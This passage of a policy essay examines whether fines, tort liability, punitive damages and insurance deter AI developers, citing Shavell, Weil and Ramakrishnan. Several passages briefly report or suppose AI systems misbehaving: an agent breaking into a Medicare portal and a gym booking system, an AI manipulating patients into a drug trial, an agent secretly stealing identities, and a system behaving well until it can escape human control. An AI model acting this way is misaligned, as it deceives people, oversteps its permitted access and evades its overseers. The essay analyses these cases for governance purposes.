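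The European ceilings are high enough to deter some violations. The GDPR's would outweigh a gain of about $450 million at the same odds. The AI Act's ceiling rises to 7% of revenue for a few practices it bans outright, including indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build a face recognition database, as Clearview did. Yet none of these ceilings is close to the $11.7 billion needed to deter the $2 billion violation in the worked example.

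Rapid growth also weakens a ceiling based on revenue, because both European laws calculate it from the previous financial year. A regulator that fined Anthropic in 2026 would have to use its 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, so the maximum fine under the 3% rule would be $138 million. By July the company was earning that in less than a day. The gap between the ceiling and current revenue would close if growth slowed, but a race to launch first is most intense while companies are growing fast.

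Actual fines also tend to fall below the ceiling. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. This was the largest GDPR fine at the time, but it came to about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, below the 4% ceiling.

Private lawsuits can cost developers much more than regulatory fines. The $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay was eight times the maximum GDPR fine based on its revenue that year. Copyright law sets an amount for each work but no overall maximum, so the total can grow very large when a developer copies millions of works. A developer that uses unlawful inputs therefore has more to fear from authors than from regulators. Penalties for unlawful conduct don't grow in the same way. If a developer skips a required safety test and nobody gets hurt, nobody has damages to claim, and the million-dollar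 fine may be the only penalty.

### Have developers changed their behaviour?

Anthropic's purchases of printed books look like a success for deterrence. Alsup found that the company had, for legal reasons, become less keen on training with pirated books, and in early 2024 it hired a former Google executive to obtain books in other ways. By then, authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, and music publishers had sued Anthropic over song lyrics in October 2023, but no book author had sued Anthropic. The threat of liability therefore seems to have changed the company's conduct more than a year before it agreed to pay a settlement. Still, it kept the pirated copies until the settlement required it to destroy them.

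Developers have also signed many licences. OpenAI made agreements with the Associated Press in July 2023, with the publisher Axel Springer that December and with News Corp in May 2024. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported that the News Corp agreement could be worth more than $250 million over five years. OpenAI signed all three before any American court had ruled on whether training a language model is fair use, so legal uncertainty may have encouraged them more than any penalty.

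Fear of lawsuits only partly explains these agreements, which also give OpenAI new articles as they appear and let ChatGPT show extracts to its users. A developer might pay for both even if training on old articles were free. Alsup's ruling may since have weakened the incentive to license books. If a second-hand copy is enough to make training lawful, a developer that wants to avoid another case like Bartz will buy second-hand books, and the author will get nothing from the sale.

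The new lawsuits don't show that developers are still breaking the law. Most of the conduct in Bartz took place in 2021 and 2022, and the final judgment came in 2026. A company that stopped using pirated material the day Anthropic settled could easily be sued in 2027 over what it did in 2023. It will take several years to find out whether the settlement changed what developers do when no one is monitoring them.

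The longer records of Google and Facebook are less encouraging, because both companies faced further FTC action despite large fines and years of supervision. The FTC put Google under a privacy order in 2011 and fined it $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking that order, seven years before the YouTube case. Facebook paid its $5 billion for breaking an earlier order, and in 2023 the FTC accused it of breaking the new one, which Facebook disputed. The cases involved different products and rules, so they do not prove that the companies ignored each penalty.

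### Research on penalties and companies

Two companies are too few to show whether penalties work. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of attempts to prevent corporate crime and found no consistent sign that punishment alone deters companies. Regular inspections did better, especially when the regulator also helped companies comply, and combining several measures had the clearest effect.

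This finding weakens the case for relying on fines alone, but it doesn't refute the deterrence condition. Most companies that break a rule are unlikely to be caught and face a modest fine if they are, so the condition predicts that punishment will often fail to deter. Only much larger fines would test whether the size of a fine can make up for a low chance of being caught. The finding fits better with Becker's evidence that raising the chance of punishment deters more than raising its severity.

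Fines can work well under close monitoring. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state's regulator fined one mill, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Most of the improvement came from mills that had not been fined but expected to be next, because they had seen that the regulator was willing to impose fines.

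An AI developer differs from a paper mill in two ways. The mills had to report their discharges every month, so a regulator could hardly miss a violation, while nobody outside a developer routinely sees its training data. A mill also saves money only while it pollutes, so a fairly small fine can outweigh one month's saving, whereas a developer that stops downloading pirated books still has what its model learned from them.

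Lost business might punish a company even when fines do not. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that American companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much through damaged reputation as through legal penalties. But *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found almost no reputational loss among polluters, whose market value fell by roughly the amount of their legal costs. The likely reason is that false accounts cheat the people a company does business with, while pollution mostly harms people who have no dealings with it.

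Pirated training data also harms people other than the developer's customers. A business that pays for Claude has no reason to expect worse service because Anthropic mistreated novelists. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year around the settlement. An unsafe release may be different, since a customer could worry that the same carelessness will damage its own business. But if the danger falls mainly on the public, customers have little reason to leave, and nearly all of the deterrence has to come from the law.

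## Can liability restrain the building of dangerous capabilities?

Authors whose books Anthropic downloaded had a claim against the company from the first day. A developer that builds a model able to help with a biological attack also benefits at once, but the harm may come years later through a stranger's misuse, or never. If it never comes, the developer pays nothing and keeps the capability. The harm may also exceed everything the developer owns, in which case it pays only what it has.

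Liability for such harm comes mainly from tort law, which lets people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. It already covers AI developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a company's researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners could sue the company for carelessness, even though it never released the model.

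### When the harm is larger than the company

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed how being judgment-proof, or unable to pay a full award, affects safety. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm treats the accident as a $30,000 loss. If the chance of the accident is 10%, the expected harm is $10,000, but this person expects to lose only $3,000 and so won't spend $5,000 on a precaution that would eliminate the risk.

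Shavell proves that when people are liable for all the harm they cause, those with few enough assets take no care, and that care increases with wealth. Limited assets also affect whether people take up a dangerous activity. In his example, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose no more than it is worth.

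The gap can be far wider for AI. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $1 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets expects to lose only $2 million, so it would not spend $3 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk. Even if victims could take all of Anthropic at the $1.3 trillion it was worth after its first day of trading, its owners' expected loss would be $130 million, and it would be lower in practice because the shares would be worth much less after a catastrophe.

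Bankruptcy would not remove the capability either, because the weights would be among the company's assets and its creditors would have good reason to sell them to the highest bidder.

The law can require companies to hold more assets or insurance before they start operating. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that such requirements may improve companies' decisions but may also shut out small firms that ought to be allowed to operate.

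### Strict liability or negligence?

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that both negligence and strict liability can lead an injurer with enough money to take the right amount of care. But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to go ahead at all. Suppose a release would earn a developer $300 million, and reasonable safeguards cost $100 million but still leave $500 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer installs the safeguards, owes the victims nothing and makes $200 million. Under strict liability, it would also have to pay for the harm, so it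 doesn't release the model because it would expect to lose $300 million.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, wants strict liability for this reason. He observes that when the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a smaller car would have been enough. He expects courts likewise to ask only whether an AI developer used the standard safety techniques. But nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe, so a developer could use every standard technique, cause a disaster and owe nothing.

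Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that courts can and do find it negligent to carry on an activity at all. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that argued this would be admitting that it released something it couldn't control, and a jury might well add punitive damages.

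This reply is convincing when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. It is less convincing for a rare catastrophe, because the developer can point to several rivals that released similar models with similar safeguards, and a jury may decide that the developer acted reasonably.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability concerns benefits that developers can't charge for. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, so it would be safer to make the model a worse teacher. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about drug doses would train its model to give everyone else too little information.

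Weil answers that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, developers and their customers will be willing to pay for the harm and keep building. Whether they will depends on how much of the value developers can collect. Suppose a release is worth $3 billion to the public, earns the developer $0.5 billion and carries $1 billion of expected harm. Strict liability would stop the release even though it would leave the public $2 billion better off. Under negligence, a court could find the release reasonable.

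Lawmakers could limit strict liability to dangerous capabilities. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI to blasting and nuclear waste, which remain hazardous even when everyone is careful. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate dangerous capabilities from the rest. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but a model that can find flaws in complicated software is useful to both attackers and defenders. To classify the second model, a court would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, much as in a negligence case.

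*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) proposes different liability rules for different kinds of AI harm. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which rule should apply to a capability with both medical and military uses.

### Does negligence work better near bankruptcy?

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. If the developer owns less than $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, because it would lose everything either way. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case it would owe nothing.

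He gives a second example with three safety programmes, a possible disaster costing $200 billion, and a developer that owns $5 billion. This table adds the expected losses:

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
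| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it has the lowest total of cost and expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced programme.

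Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. These figures support that conclusion only for the advanced programme. If a jury would accept that programme as reasonable care, the developer should adopt it, because it would then avoid all liability for $50 million. But if a jury would insist on the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk being held liable. Even if it did nothing, it could expect to lose at most $100 million, so no liability rule can make it spend $200 million on the comprehensive programme.

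A developer with about $30 billion would choose the comprehensive programme under negligence, but under strict liability it would need about $37.5 billion. Shavell proved the general result in 1986. Negligence has this advantage only for companies within a certain range of wealth, and only if juries can recognise good safety work.

Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win in court because they don't have to prove what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would give victims much of that benefit by letting a jury infer carelessness from egregious model behaviour alone. Weil worries that victims will struggle to prove that a skipped test would have prevented their injury, since nobody can trace the cause through the model's weights. Ramakrishnan answers that judges often relax the requirement for proof of causation when a defendant was clearly careless.

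Product liability, a mixture of strict and fault-based rules for defective goods, would not fill all the gaps. It covers only what a company sells or distributes, so it would not apply if thieves stole a dangerous model from the developer's computers, or if the model caused harm while the developer was using it internally.

### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Whichever liability rule applies, a court can't collect $10 trillion from a developer after a catastrophe. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it.

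In one of Weil's examples, a company uses an AI system to recruit patients for a drug trial. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those patients. But the accident shows that the system will deceive and coerce people in ways its makers never intended, and a more capable system with the same flaw could do far more damage. He would therefore have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened.

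Take again the release with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, and suppose it also has a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that the developer can pay for. The punitive damages for each smaller accident would be

(chance of catastrophe × loss) / chance of smaller accident = (1/10,000 × $10 trillion) / (1/10) = $10 billion

The developer has a 1 in 10 chance of paying $10 billion in punitive damages, so it expects to pay $1 billion, the full expected cost of the catastrophe. Suppose the smaller accident does $50 million of damage, and a $400 million safeguard would halve the risk of both the accident and the catastrophe. With ordinary damages alone, the safeguard would be worth only a few million dollars to the developer. Punitive damages would add $500 million to that value, so the developer would buy it.

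However, the developer might find a cheaper measure that makes the smaller accidents half as likely but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. It would then save the same $500 million without making anyone much safer. Weil concedes that developers might eliminate the warnings rather than the risk. He replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that the damages should depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so an accident unrelated to any catastrophe would bring little or no extra penalty. The formula also corrects for the problem if the court notices that the smaller accidents have become half as likely, because the damages for each one should then double.

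The proposal also works only if smaller accidents are common. In the example there are 1,000 for every catastrophe. If there were only ten, damages for each would have to be $1 trillion, which almost no company could pay. Weil accepts that the method fails in that case. He also describes a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system might cause no smaller accidents, so the method could be weakest against one of the dangers that worry him most.

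To set punitive damages for a catastrophe that didn't happen, a court would need to estimate how likely it was. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the damages range from $100 billion to $1 billion. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that liability has the advantage of working even when experts disagree, because courts respond to injuries that have happened. That is true of compensation, but these punitive damages would depend on the estimates that experts disagree about.

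In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. In the example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. At nine times, they would be $450 million, and the developer would expect to pay $45 million rather than $1 billion. Courts may consider the harm that could have occurred, but nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt is outside the lawsuit, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming such people.

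Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, and a developer that took every known precaution has shown neither. A legislature could instead create a civil penalty payable to the state, though the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

**The developer's money.** Damages would have to be about $58 billion to count as $1 billion in the developer's decision, assuming a four-year delay and a 30% chance that an accident leads to payment, as in the earlier examples. Anthropic had more than twice that in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. A start-up would count the damages only up to the amount it had in the bank, so Weil's proposal reduces the judgment-proof problem without solving it. He would also require liability insurance.

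### Would a developer want to know?

Even if courts could set the right penalty, liability can discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. Ramakrishnan considers this especially disturbing for AI.

A company that tests a product for danger creates evidence that may later help a victim prove the product caused the injury. The test may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Suppose victims of a $500 million disaster would have a 10% chance of proving their case without the developer's internal test results and a 60% chance with them. If the disaster happens, having those results raises the developer's expected payment from $50 million to $300 million. A developer that doesn't intend to act on the results would therefore be better off not running the test.

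Makers of drugs, chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products. American AI developers face much weaker requirements, and they know far more about their models than anyone else. Outside experts often depend on the developers for access, and Ramakrishnan notes that many leading independent testers used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them.

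Strict liability would only partly help. Victims would no longer need evidence of carelessness, but evidence of what caused the harm would matter even more. A developer could make that evidence harder to find by publishing the weights, because it can log what customers do through its own service but not what strangers do with a downloaded copy. Negligence liability at least gives the developer a reason to hesitate before publishing, since a jury might find publication itself unreasonable.

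Negligence liability also gives developers some reason to test. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that courts treat failure to follow the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so a developer that skipped a test all its rivals ran would be taking a large legal risk. But no customary test exists for dangers nobody has studied yet, which are the ones society most needs developers to investigate.

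A second perverse incentive arises after a disaster. Suppose a developer realises it has caused more harm than it can pay for, but a court won't rule for several years. It is probably ruined unless it becomes much richer in the meantime, so it has little to lose by racing ahead with something even riskier. Ramakrishnan calls this gambling for resurrection, and a developer that still has its weights is well placed to try it.

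He suggests several changes that legislatures could make:

- Developers would pay extra damages if they harmed someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm.
- They would also pay more if they had not hired independent experts to look for such risks.
- After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such experts, or had skipped a precaution that a comparable rival used.

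The last proposal could reach people who would otherwise keep their fortunes when their company goes bankrupt. Still, Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks, and must let officials or independent experts check their work before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now writes that they are emerging.

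### A break-in with little damage

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the government until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

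OpenAI might have owed nothing under tort law for an incident like this. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar hypothetical under American law, in which a malfunctioning model repeatedly enters someone's database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. A person who did this might violate a federal computer crime statute, but the owner can't get compensation under tort law. Strict liability wouldn't change that, because the owner would still have to prove a kind of harm that the law recognises, even without having to prove fault. Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a new duty for such cases.

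If a court did recognise the claim and the government had spent $2 million on its investigation, compensation for that amount would be trivial for OpenAI. Under Weil's proposal, the court would base punitive damages on the risk of a larger disaster with the same cause. If break-ins of this kind were 1,000 times as common as a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $1 billion, but if they were 100,000 times as common, the damages would be only $10 million. The punitive damages depend entirely on this ratio, and nobody knows which figure is closer.

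Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports an even smaller Australian case. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's reservation system and removed another customer to make room for him. Hardly anyone would sue over a missed class, yet the behaviour could be a useful warning. Liability depends on the size of the injury, which in this case is a poor measure of the danger.

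Public authorities can investigate without proving that anyone lost money. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about another incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The attorneys general may be able to use consumer protection, privacy or computer crime laws where nobody has a tort claim.

### The case for less liability

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) himself describes several problems that liability can't solve. A company that pays for safety research can't keep the benefits from its rivals, so it will probably do too little of it even if it has to pay for all the harm it causes. Nobody could easily sue over AI's effects on an election. Developers could move to countries with weaker laws, and governments that build or use AI have little to fear from lawsuits. If smaller accidents turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring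 developers to get approval before release.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should play only a supporting role. Weil argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI while strangers bear most of the risk, an imbalance that liability addresses directly.

The policy writer Dean Ball makes the opposite case in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He points out that American innovation has often flourished where the law limited liability, as it did for COVID vaccines, rocket launches and the internet. Software companies have mostly escaped lawsuits by making customers accept contracts that disclaim responsibility. Ball fears that judges will end this protection for AI case by case, without a legislature having decided that they should.

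He considers two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for limits on liability, or they could gain protection from lawsuits by following recognised safety practices. He also proposes replacing tort claims with contracts in which AI systems negotiate who pays for which risks.

A safe harbour would let a careful developer know before a release that it was protected, and would reduce the risk that a large penalty deters lawful work. But it would deter dangerous releases only to the extent that the recognised practices prevent them. Contracts are limited because the victims of an engineered pandemic will not have signed one. Ball accepts that his contract system would not cover catastrophes on its own.

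He also argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent very rare disasters, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. That would be a serious weakness in ordinary liability for catastrophes, but less so in Weil's punitive damages, because a manager who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe may still take seriously a 1 in 10 chance of losing $10 billion.

America capped liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and later strengthened its detailed nuclear safety rules. Weil thinks a similar cap would be wrong for AI. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose is to compensate victims, and that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not an advanced AI system.

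### New laws and bills

American courts are unlikely to adopt strict liability for AI soon. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that they probably won't do so under current law if they see AI as socially useful. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed in a lawsuit by a mother whose son had killed himself. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026. OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over deaths, mental distress and other alleged harms.

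Legislators have mostly responded to these injuries rather than to the risk of mass harm. The table gives some of the main state and federal measures:

| Law or bill | Status | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Enacted 2025 | Stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously |
| California SB 243 | Enacted 2025 | Lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots |
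| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Proposed 2025 | Would let people sue AI developers under product liability principles |
| Rhode Island SB 358 | Proposed 2025 | Would make developers liable for some wrongful acts by their models |
| Florida SB 482 | Proposed 2026 | Would let minors and their guardians claim up to $10,000 per violation by a companion chatbot operator |
| RISE Act (federal) | Proposed 2025 | Would protect developers from some claims over tools for professionals if they disclose enough about their models |

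Weil, who helped design the Rhode Island bill, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, which the agent secretly does by stealing people's identities. Under the bill, the developer would have to pay if the agent's conduct would be a tort for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. The bill would make it easier to sue over fraud by an AI agent, but it would probably not have helped with an intrusion like the one at Medicare if the same conduct by a human would not have been a tort.

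In 2025 the House of Representatives included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI regulations in a budget bill. Weil objected that it would replace state liability rules with nothing. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of personal data can claim compensation without proving that the developer was careless. If a developer defies a court order to hand over relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives developers less reason to hide test results, but it doesn't discourage them from skipping the tests altogether.

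The directive is much less useful against a catastrophe. It doesn't cover property used only for business, so a power company couldn't claim under it for equipment destroyed in an AI-assisted attack. In most cases a developer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

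## Can insurance turn a later penalty into a present cost?

A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model may care little about a court judgment years away, and it can ignore any part it could never pay. Compulsory liability insurance would make it pay a premium before the release. The law would forbid a release unless an insurer had promised to compensate victims up to a set amount.

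The insurer would estimate its expected payouts, then charge a premium that covers them plus its own costs and profit. The developer owes the premium even if nothing goes wrong. Because the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, it has a reason to investigate the developer before selling. It may charge less if the developer installs safeguards, or refuse to sell without them. If cover is compulsory and no other insurer will sell it, that refusal stops the release.

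### Premiums that follow conduct

Insurance can also weaken deterrence through moral hazard, because a developer has less reason to prevent accidents that its insurer will pay for. The effect on deterrence depends on whether the premium changes with the developer's conduct.

Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a $60 million safeguard would halve that chance. The developer has $2 billion and is certain to be liable for any harm. This table gives its expected cost, leaving out the price of the safeguard and the insurer's overheads:

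| Arrangement | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Full cover, premium based on risk | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Full cover, flat premium | $150 million | $150 million | Nothing |

With a risk-based premium, the developer buys the safeguard because it saves more than it costs. A flat premium gives the developer even less reason to buy it than having no insurance would. It can still prevent a release that would earn less than $150 million, but it gives a developer that releases anyway no reason to be careful.

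Shavell shows that a risk-based premium can lead even a fully insured company to take the right amount of care, provided the insurer can observe what the company does. If it can't, the insurer will usually sell only partial cover, so that the company still bears some of the loss. That would hardly help here, because even if the developer had to pay the first $1 billion of any loss, the safeguard would save it only $5 million.

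Underground fuel tanks provide some evidence that insurance can turn a later penalty into a present cost. Yin, Kunreuther and White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that leaks fell by more than 20% after an American state closed its public clean-up fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance. Insurers charged more for leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced or closed them. But an insurer can look up a tank's age, and nobody has an equally simple measure of how dangerous an AI model is.

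The example also assumed that the developer would certainly be liable and would pay at once. Suppose instead that victims have a 30% chance of winning and would receive the money four years later, as in the earlier examples. An insurer that discounts future money at 5% a year would charge about 25 cents for each dollar of damages. An uninsured developer that discounts at 15% would count that dollar as only 17 cents, so insurance offsets some of the effect of the delay, but not the chance that the developer escapes liability. The safeguard would now reduce the premium by only $25 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it either, since its expected payments would fall by the same $25 million.

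Insurance therefore cannot make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others unless the companies are liable for those costs. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a draft California policy report, makes this point.

### What insurance leaves with the developer

Even an accurate premium is based on the harm to others, which may be much smaller than the developer's gain. In the earlier example of the publisher's archive, the developer owed $2 million in damages and gained a head start worth $40 million. If it could insure against the damages, the premium would be around $2 million at most, and the developer would keep the head start.

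Insurance generally doesn't cover an order to give up the gain. In *Level 3 v. Federal Insurance* (2001), a US appeals court held that a company suffers no insurable loss when it has to return something it wrongfully took. But insurance may still cover a payment labeled "disgorgement". In 2021 New York's highest court ruled for the investment bank Bear Stearns in a dispute with its insurers over $140 million that it had paid to the SEC as disgorgement. The sum represented its customers' profits, so the bank was not asking its insurers to replace its own gain.

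Some American jurisdictions also bar insurance against punitive damages and certain fines, as Shavell notes. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, doesn't allow insurance for punitive damages. Under its insurance code, insurers are not liable for losses their customers cause wilfully. A developer that deliberately breaks the law there will probably have to pay much of the resulting cost itself.

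These restrictions help deterrence, because a developer that could insure against an $11.7 billion fine for a flat premium would have little reason to avoid the fine. But they also mean that insurance premiums can't make the developer pay in advance for penalties aimed at its gain. Weil's proposal to combine punitive damages for near-catastrophes with compulsory insurance would need an exception in states that ban insurance for punitive damages.

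Insurance can still prevent some gains from unlawful conduct. If the law forbids releasing an uninsured model, and an insurer refuses to cover one until its safeguards are ready, the developer can't get a head start by releasing it early. An insurer could also ask where the training data came from before agreeing to cover the model. But the developer may already have trained the model by the time it needs cover, and the insurer cares only about the damages it might have to pay.

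### The market in late 2026

Many insurers are trying to avoid AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One exclusion, proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley, applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of a false accusation. AIG has obtained the right to use an exclusion but says it has no plans to do so. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were still spreading and that most insurance brokers' clients had not checked their policies.

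Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. Past losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so insurers have no typical claim on which to base a premium. They can cover thousands of houses because few burn down at the same time, but a defect in one AI model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once. Insurers also struggle to examine the most capable models because developers restrict access to them. Analysts at the broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that this forces insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

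A few specialists do sell AI cover. Munich Re pays if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. AIUC requires its customers to meet a safety standard and has outsiders test their systems every quarter, so it already works much as supporters of compulsory insurance hope. But covering the $20 billion accident in the example would take 400 of its largest policies.

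The leading developers have more cover, but not much compared with their risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in a settlement with authors and publishers. Anthropic's insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company warned investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

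OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, insurance companies that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can set aside money for future claims. But unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers, the developer is paying premiums to itself, and nobody independent has to judge whether its models are safe.

Cristian Trout of AIUC estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. Trout thought in 2025 that a sudden liability of that size could bankrupt most AI start-ups, though perhaps not Anthropic. Anthropic now has more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. Insurance would therefore add little to what Anthropic's victims could collect, but it could add a great deal for victims of a smaller developer. For the richest developers, the main benefit of insurance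 would be that an outsider inspects the model and prices the risk before release.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to buy liability insurance. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that SB 53 also lacks the focus on liability found in SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. A bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would rely on licensed inspectors instead of insurers. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make insurance compulsory, as the United States does for nuclear power.

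### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s, private insurers would not sell American utilities enough cover for a major nuclear accident, and the utilities did not want to build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited their liability and had the government cover part of it. After several changes, the system now has three layers:

1. The operator of each large plant buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), which a group of insurance companies runs jointly.
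2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the country share the extra cost, up to about $166 million per reactor. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion.
3. Above that total, the nuclear industry owes nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, but victims bear the remaining loss unless taxpayers help them.

In the first layer, ANI's nuclear engineers inspect plants regularly, and ANI charges higher premiums for those they rate as riskier. In the second layer, a careless owner pays no more per reactor than a careful one, but every owner has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top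 executives lost their jobs.

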